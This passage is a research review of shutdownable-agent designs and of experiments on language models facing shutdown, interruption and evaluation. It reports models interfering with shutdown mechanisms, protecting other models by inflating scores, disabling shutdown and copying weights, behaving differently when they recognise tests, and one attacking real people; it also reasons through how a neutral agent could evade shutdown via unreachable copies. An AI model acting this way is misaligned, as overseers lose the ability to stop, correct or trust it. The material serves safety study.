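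*Towards shutdownable agents: Generalizing stochastic choice in RL agents and LLMs* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested neural-network agents on grids they had not seen in training. The agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. Their choices of how long to run were rated from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing evenly between lengths. Two kinds of DReST agent rated 0.75 and 0.77, while agents with an ordinary reward rated 0. The DReST agents also earned a larger share of the best possible score for their chosen length, 74% compared with 67% and 64%. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

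They also trained four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters on written choices about when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. The models learned to vary the shutdown time while nearly always choosing the better work. The researchers then tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence shutdown, which the training had not covered. In one question, a legal summary will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, and there is a 65% chance that it comes early. Writing a script would cut that chance to 25% but lower both scores by 2. This would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would write the script, while a neutral agent would not.

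The table shows how often the models chose to pay, including on a second test where paying raised the expected score by less.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Smaller gain, ordinary reward | Smaller gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

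These figures come from an October 2026 revision, for which the researchers reran the experiments after finding that the order of the options had affected earlier results. DReST moved every model in the right direction, and added randomness alone would not explain the two results below 50%. But a neutral agent would never pay, and every trained model still paid at least about two-thirds of the time on the main test. The models learned to choose between lengths at random much better than they learned the neutrality that is supposed to follow from it. The tests also used hypothetical questions, not agents with real control over their shutdown.

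### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents less useful because extra time is often worth having. If pressing a button extends a run from 2 steps to 5, a DReST agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares each run with the best one of the same length. They acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test.

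Thornley argues that agents will rarely face such a direct choice in deployment and can still make long-term investments. But if running out of time counts as shutdown, an agent that needs ten more minutes to finish a user's backup would not give up anything to ask for the extra time.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. Stealing makes shutdown before the next step 99% likely, while honest work makes it 1% likely, and an agent that survives earns another $100. Honest work therefore yields about $100 on average and stealing about $3. A neutral agent still steals, because stealing yields $1 more whether shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101).

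Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. That answers the worry about losing control, but retraining can't undo irreversible harm. The threat of shutdown doesn't deter this agent, so its other preferences have to keep it from causing such harm in the first place.

A neutral agent may also gain by arranging in advance to resist shutdown only after good news. Late shutdowns then coincide with good luck more often, so the average payoff given a late shutdown rises. In Thornley's example, building a robot to do this raises that average from 2.5 to about 3.3 and leaves the payoff for an early shutdown unchanged. Thornley expects such arrangements to take enough resources to deter the agent. If one is still worthwhile, the agent will choose the version that takes the fewest resources, which people are likely to notice because hiding it would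 take more. This is plausible if the agent has to build a robot, but less so if it only has to write a few lines of code.

An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off than when it started, which might give it a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and keeping to it.

### Stopping well while neutral about shutdown

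An optimal stopper cares about when it stops, but a POST agent should not care when it is shut down. Whether these conflict depends on what counts as shutdown. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. Under this definition, a robot wrecked by a car has not been shut down, so a neutral robot can still take care when crossing the road. Thornley does not apply the definition to agents that halt or escalate, so the rest of this argument is an inference from it.

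If only the shutdown signal ends a trajectory, then halting, abstaining and handing a decision to a person are all actions within a trajectory. The agent can have ordinary preferences about these actions and can use the usual stopping rule for each possible shutdown time.

Suppose the agent can stop now for a value of 0.50 or run tests first for a value of 0.70, but gets nothing if it is shut down before the tests finish. If it gives early shutdown a weight of 20%, testing is worth 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, so it tests. Now suppose it could give up 0.05 of value to make early shutdown almost impossible. An ordinary agent that thinks early shutdown has a 20% chance would do this, because testing would then be worth about 0.65. The neutral agent would still give early shutdown a weight of 20%, so preventing it would only lower the value of testing from 0.56 to 0.51. The neutral agent therefore chooses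 well when to stop and allows for being shut down, but does not give up value to prevent shutdown.

Neutrality could make an agent more willing to escalate. Suppose reporting a doubt would improve the current task by 0.30 but raise the chance of shutdown from 1% to 50%, and later tasks are worth 10 to the agent. An ordinary agent would lose 4.90 in expected value from later tasks, so it stays quiet. A neutral agent gains 0.30 whether shutdown comes early or late, so it reports the doubt.

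The combination fails if training doesn't distinguish shutdown from stops that the agent chooses. Cullen and colleagues suggest that companies could let agents affect their trajectory length, for example by emitting a stop token, and then train them with DReST. If the same token also means "I have finished" or "a person should decide", DReST will teach the agent to stop at random times. In the example without shutdown, stopping at once for 0.50 and testing first for 0.70 would each earn the maximum score for their length, so the agent would choose each half the time and average 0.60. Developers would need separate signals for shutdown and for stops that the agent chooses.

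An agent could also exploit the distinction by handing its work to another program. Suppose it will produce 1 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. By giving up 0.50, it can start a copy that the shutdown signal does not reach. The copy will finish the job, so the result is 2.50 either way. With equal weights, the average rises from 2 to 2.50, so the agent starts the copy. It has given up nothing to delay its own shutdown, but shutdown no longer stops the work. According to a reply in the online discussion of Cullen and colleagues' paper, POST alone does not guarantee against this, but exact copies would also be neutral and the agent would not give anything up to hide them. Carey and Everitt's definition closes this gap more directly, because shutdown counts only when every program the agent has started has stopped.

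If an operator cuts the power without sending the shutdown signal, the definition treats the power cut like the car that hits the robot, and the agent may accept losses to prevent it. Operators would therefore have to make every method of stopping the agent, including emergency ones, count as the signal.

Preferences between trajectories also don't determine what the agent does after the signal arrives, because the trajectory is by definition already over. Developers still need another way to make the agent stop, such as the obedience condition from the first family of designs or hardware that cuts the power.

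## How language models respond to shutdown and interruption

The case for designs such as POST rests on an argument about incentives. Several research groups have also tested what language models do when someone tells them to stop or change course mid-task.

### Shutdown during a simple task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked on a simple task in an environment that contained a mechanism for shutting it down. In the first version of the experiment, the model was solving a short set of mathematics problems when it received a notice that its computer was about to shut down. It could allow the shutdown and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere with the mechanism and continue working.

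Several leading models of 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown. Some did so even when the prompt told them not to, in up to 97% of trials, though that rate was not typical. In the first round of tests, in July 2025, Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, whether or not the prompt told them to allow shutdown.

Resistance also depended on how strong and clear the instruction was, and on where it appeared. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd because OpenAI says it trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users'.

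### Rival explanations

One explanation is that training rewards models for finishing tasks, so they treat a shutdown as an obstacle. When models were asked why they had interfered, their answers often gave finishing the task as the reason. These answers are unreliable, though. One model's answer cited an instruction to override the shutdown, when its actual instructions were to allow it.

A change to the scoring gives better evidence. An outside experimenter rewrote the prompt so that the model would earn points for the user's task until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. In the terms of the incentive formula, the notice now reduces the value of continuing to zero. The experimenter then added a warning much like one that had increased resistance in the original tests, that the model would never run again. With the new prompt, the warning made no appreciable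 difference. (The experimenter had tuned the prompt on two of the models, so the results for those two probably flatter it.)

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a related Google DeepMind result from March 2026. The researchers found that models' earlier attempts to avoid shutdown through blackmail and other covert means came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. The attempts almost disappeared when the prompts left out such language.

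A second explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous, but this accounts for only some of the resistance. The first prompts told models both to complete the problems and to allow shutdown, and a model could not always do both. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, resistance fell, but one OpenAI coding model still prevented shutdown in 47% of trials.

The third explanation is self-preservation. In its favour, the warning about never running again increased resistance in every model the researchers tried it on. An agent that cared only about the mathematics problems should have ignored that warning, since it would lose the problems either way. But the warning was implausible, and a model that took it for fiction may have been imitating stories about AI. A strong wish to survive should not vanish when the scoring changes, so the drive to finish seems to explain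 most of the behaviour better. Turner's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, however, quotes the researchers as saying that they lack robust explanations.

### Shutdown requests during recorded work

Mathematics problems with a shutdown notice in the middle do not look much like ordinary work. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, describe a way to turn any recording of an agent at work into a shutdown test:

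1. Cut the recording off at a randomly chosen point.
2. Insert a request to shut down, such as an order from a manager or a notice that the task has been cancelled.
3. Give the conversation so far to the model under test.
4. Record whether it stops, postpones, refuses or simply carries on working.

Before deciding whether to obey a shutdown request, the model can ask the software to check the request's digital signature. Agents are supposed to ignore instructions that strangers plant in files and web pages, so without this check, a model that keeps working may just be guarding against a fake request rather than resisting shutdown.

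The researchers tested seven models on software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2) and recorded sessions between developers and coding agents (SWE-chat). They used 50 tasks from each collection, six wordings and ten stopping points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model did not comply. The last two columns come from a smaller set of runs with no trusted operator and no signature.

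| Model | Bugs | Command line | Developer sessions | Bugs, no signature | Command line, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
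| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |

Without signatures, a model that readily obeys real requests may also obey false ones. The researchers planted 32 shutdown requests per model in files and query results, all of which the model should have ignored. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Cautious prompts produced a similar trade-off in the benchmarks of voluntary stopping. A signature gives the model a way to tell real requests from false ones. It may not fully explain the lower rates, because the main runs also named a trusted operator and reminded the model that it could check.

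Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the request. In the developer sessions, failures that followed a successful check made up 61% of all failures to comply and a little under 1% of all responses. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

The models' stated reasons for not complying differed between collections. On command-line jobs, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39%), although few of those models used the check. On the developer sessions, the most common reason was that the task came first (26%). In another 19% of the failures there, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like a mistake about the controls than resistance. On software bugs, the models gave no reason in about half of the failures.

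It is unclear whether newer models resist shutdown less. Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from the same families as the three models that Schlatter and colleagues name, and none exceeded 1.1% in the main runs. But in the earlier experiment the model could interfere with a shutdown before it happened, while in ShutdownMod it could only respond to a request that had already arrived. Nobody has run the old and new models through the same test, so the apparent improvement may be partly or wholly due to the change of method. In the smaller runs, Fable 5 also ignored almost a quarter of command-line requests when it could not verify them.

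### Protecting other models

In a 2026 study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, a model had to evaluate another model or manage the server that held that model's files. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown or deletion. Kahn reports that all seven models tested sometimes protected the other model. They inflated its scores, disabled its shutdown mechanism, or copied its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when its records described a good relationship with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused the task openly and called it unethical.

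The drive to finish a task can't easily explain this, because finishing the task would have shut the other model down. The other model also wasn't obviously useful. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, explains that the records described trust games so that the other model would not seem relevant to the current job or later ones.

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports critics' suggestions that the models may have recognised a simulation or copied the way people protect each other, and the objection that talk of loyalty treats software as human. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and does not claim a motive. The standard prompt is also open to criticism because it removed the option of escalating; models were told that they could not ask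 for clarification and did not need permission to complete the task. The follow-up includes one version without this passage and another that replaces the weights with a customer database, to test whether models simply rescue anything valuable.

A separate replication with five of the models also found that models did more for partners they had reason to trust. The size of the effect was less stable, and Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models tested protected the person about as much as they had protected the other model. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs and fits better with another explanation the original researchers offer, that safety training has taught models too broad an idea of harm.

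In one test of a model's response to its own shutdown, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another model, compared with 1% when it did not. The incentive formula does not account for this difference unless the agent's payoff includes what happens to others.

### Interruptions that change the task

Users interrupt agents more often to correct something than to shut them down. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether web agents can adapt. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on simulated websites, including an online shop and a discussion forum. The agent starts on an incomplete or mistaken request, and by default the user interrupts about 60% of the way through to add a requirement, correct an error or withdraw a condition. The agent's earlier clicks and edits stay in place.

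Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 55% of tasks when users added a requirement, compared with 13% in runs where it never received the addition. The other five models completed about 22% to 44%. Most successes came within ten actions of the interruption. In tasks where users corrected a mistake, most models almost never succeeded without receiving the correction, so the gains show that they used it.

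These figures do not measure how much harm the interruption did, because the comparison runs lacked information the agent needed. A failure after the update may only mean that the task was too hard. A fairer comparison would give the agent the complete request at the start.

The agents in InterruptBench had no reason to resist interruption, since the new message specified what would count as success. They still failed often, and the failed runs tended to use many tokens. When the message added a requirement, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 2,600 more tokens than in the comparison run on tasks where both runs failed. An agent can handle an interruption badly even when it has no incentive to avoid it, so removing that incentive will not fix these failures.

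### Comparison with the incentive models

According to the incentive formula, an agent gains more by preventing a stop the more it values the unfinished work, and it gains nothing if it cannot influence the stop. The experiments mostly vary factors other than the value of the work and the agent's influence.

| Experiment | Value of the unfinished work | Agent's influence over the stop |
|---|---|---|
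| Schlatter and colleagues | Simple tasks; the main changes are to the instructions | Can interfere with the mechanism |
| ShutdownMod | Changes only indirectly, with the wording and the stopping point | Can ignore a request but can't prevent it |
| Peer protection | The study varies trust in the other model instead | Can affect another model's shutdown |
| InterruptBench | The update redefines success | None over whether the update arrives |

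ShutdownMod comes closest to varying the value of the work. In one of its six requests, the model reads that the task has been cancelled and nobody will use the changes, so carrying on is pointless. This wording had the lowest non-compliance rate in all three collections. On the developer sessions, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. The formula predicts this, but the evidence is weak because the wordings also differ in other ways. An emergency order from a human overseer, which does not mention the value of the work, had a rate of only 0.4%.

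Non-compliance did not vary consistently with the stopping point either. On software bugs, it rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, partly because more models said they had nearly finished. On command-line jobs, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%, and on the developer sessions it hardly changed. Biyani and colleagues measured position by counting messages or tool results, which may be only weakly related to how much work remains.

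The hypothetical questions that Cullen and colleagues used to test DReST provide more direct evidence for the formula, since all four models paid less often to influence shutdown when the gain was smaller.

These experiments don't test whether agents resist shutdown before anyone asks them to stop, which in theory is much of the danger. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would score as fully compliant. A better experiment would let the agent affect whether the request is sent, keep the task fixed, and vary what a shutdown does to it. An agent that cares only about the task would lose little if its work resumed from the same point the next day, but much more if the shutdown deleted the work. The experimenter could separately vary whether the same model will ever run again, which should matter only to an agent that cares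 about its own survival.

Compliance also matters only if someone can send a request and the activity then ends. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one. ShutdownMod does not test those means because it counts an agreement to terminate as a stop, whether or not any program ends.

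### Models that recognise a test

A shutdown test is informative only if the model would behave similarly in real use, which is getting harder to assume. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of cases in one of its tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Vincent Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models in ShutdownMod, has also remarked during a safety test that the scenario was probably fictional.

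Suppose a model recognises 96% of shutdown tests as tests and always complies with those. If it resists a quarter of the requests it believes are real, its measured resistance rate will be only 1%, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's on command-line jobs.

Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar production situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test greatly improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and greatly worsened them if it was wrong. A model that mistakes a shutdown test for a test of persistence might therefore resist shutdown more than it would in real use.

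Other models do behave differently when told only that they are being tested. In a small experiment on cheating, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If the effect of test awareness differs this much between two versions of the same model, a developer can't correct for it with a single adjustment.

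Using recorded work may make tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the shutdown exchange included, the average was 0.95 for software bugs, 0.98 for command-line jobs and 0.79 for developer sessions. Genuine transcripts from deployed systems averaged 0.81, about the same as the developer sessions. But adding the shutdown exchange had raised the developer sessions' average from 0.43. The estimates may also differ from the tested model's own, since it may detect different clues.

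A model can behave harmfully even when it believes it is in a test. In July 2026, during one of the institute's security evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model concludes in its reasoning that nothing is real.
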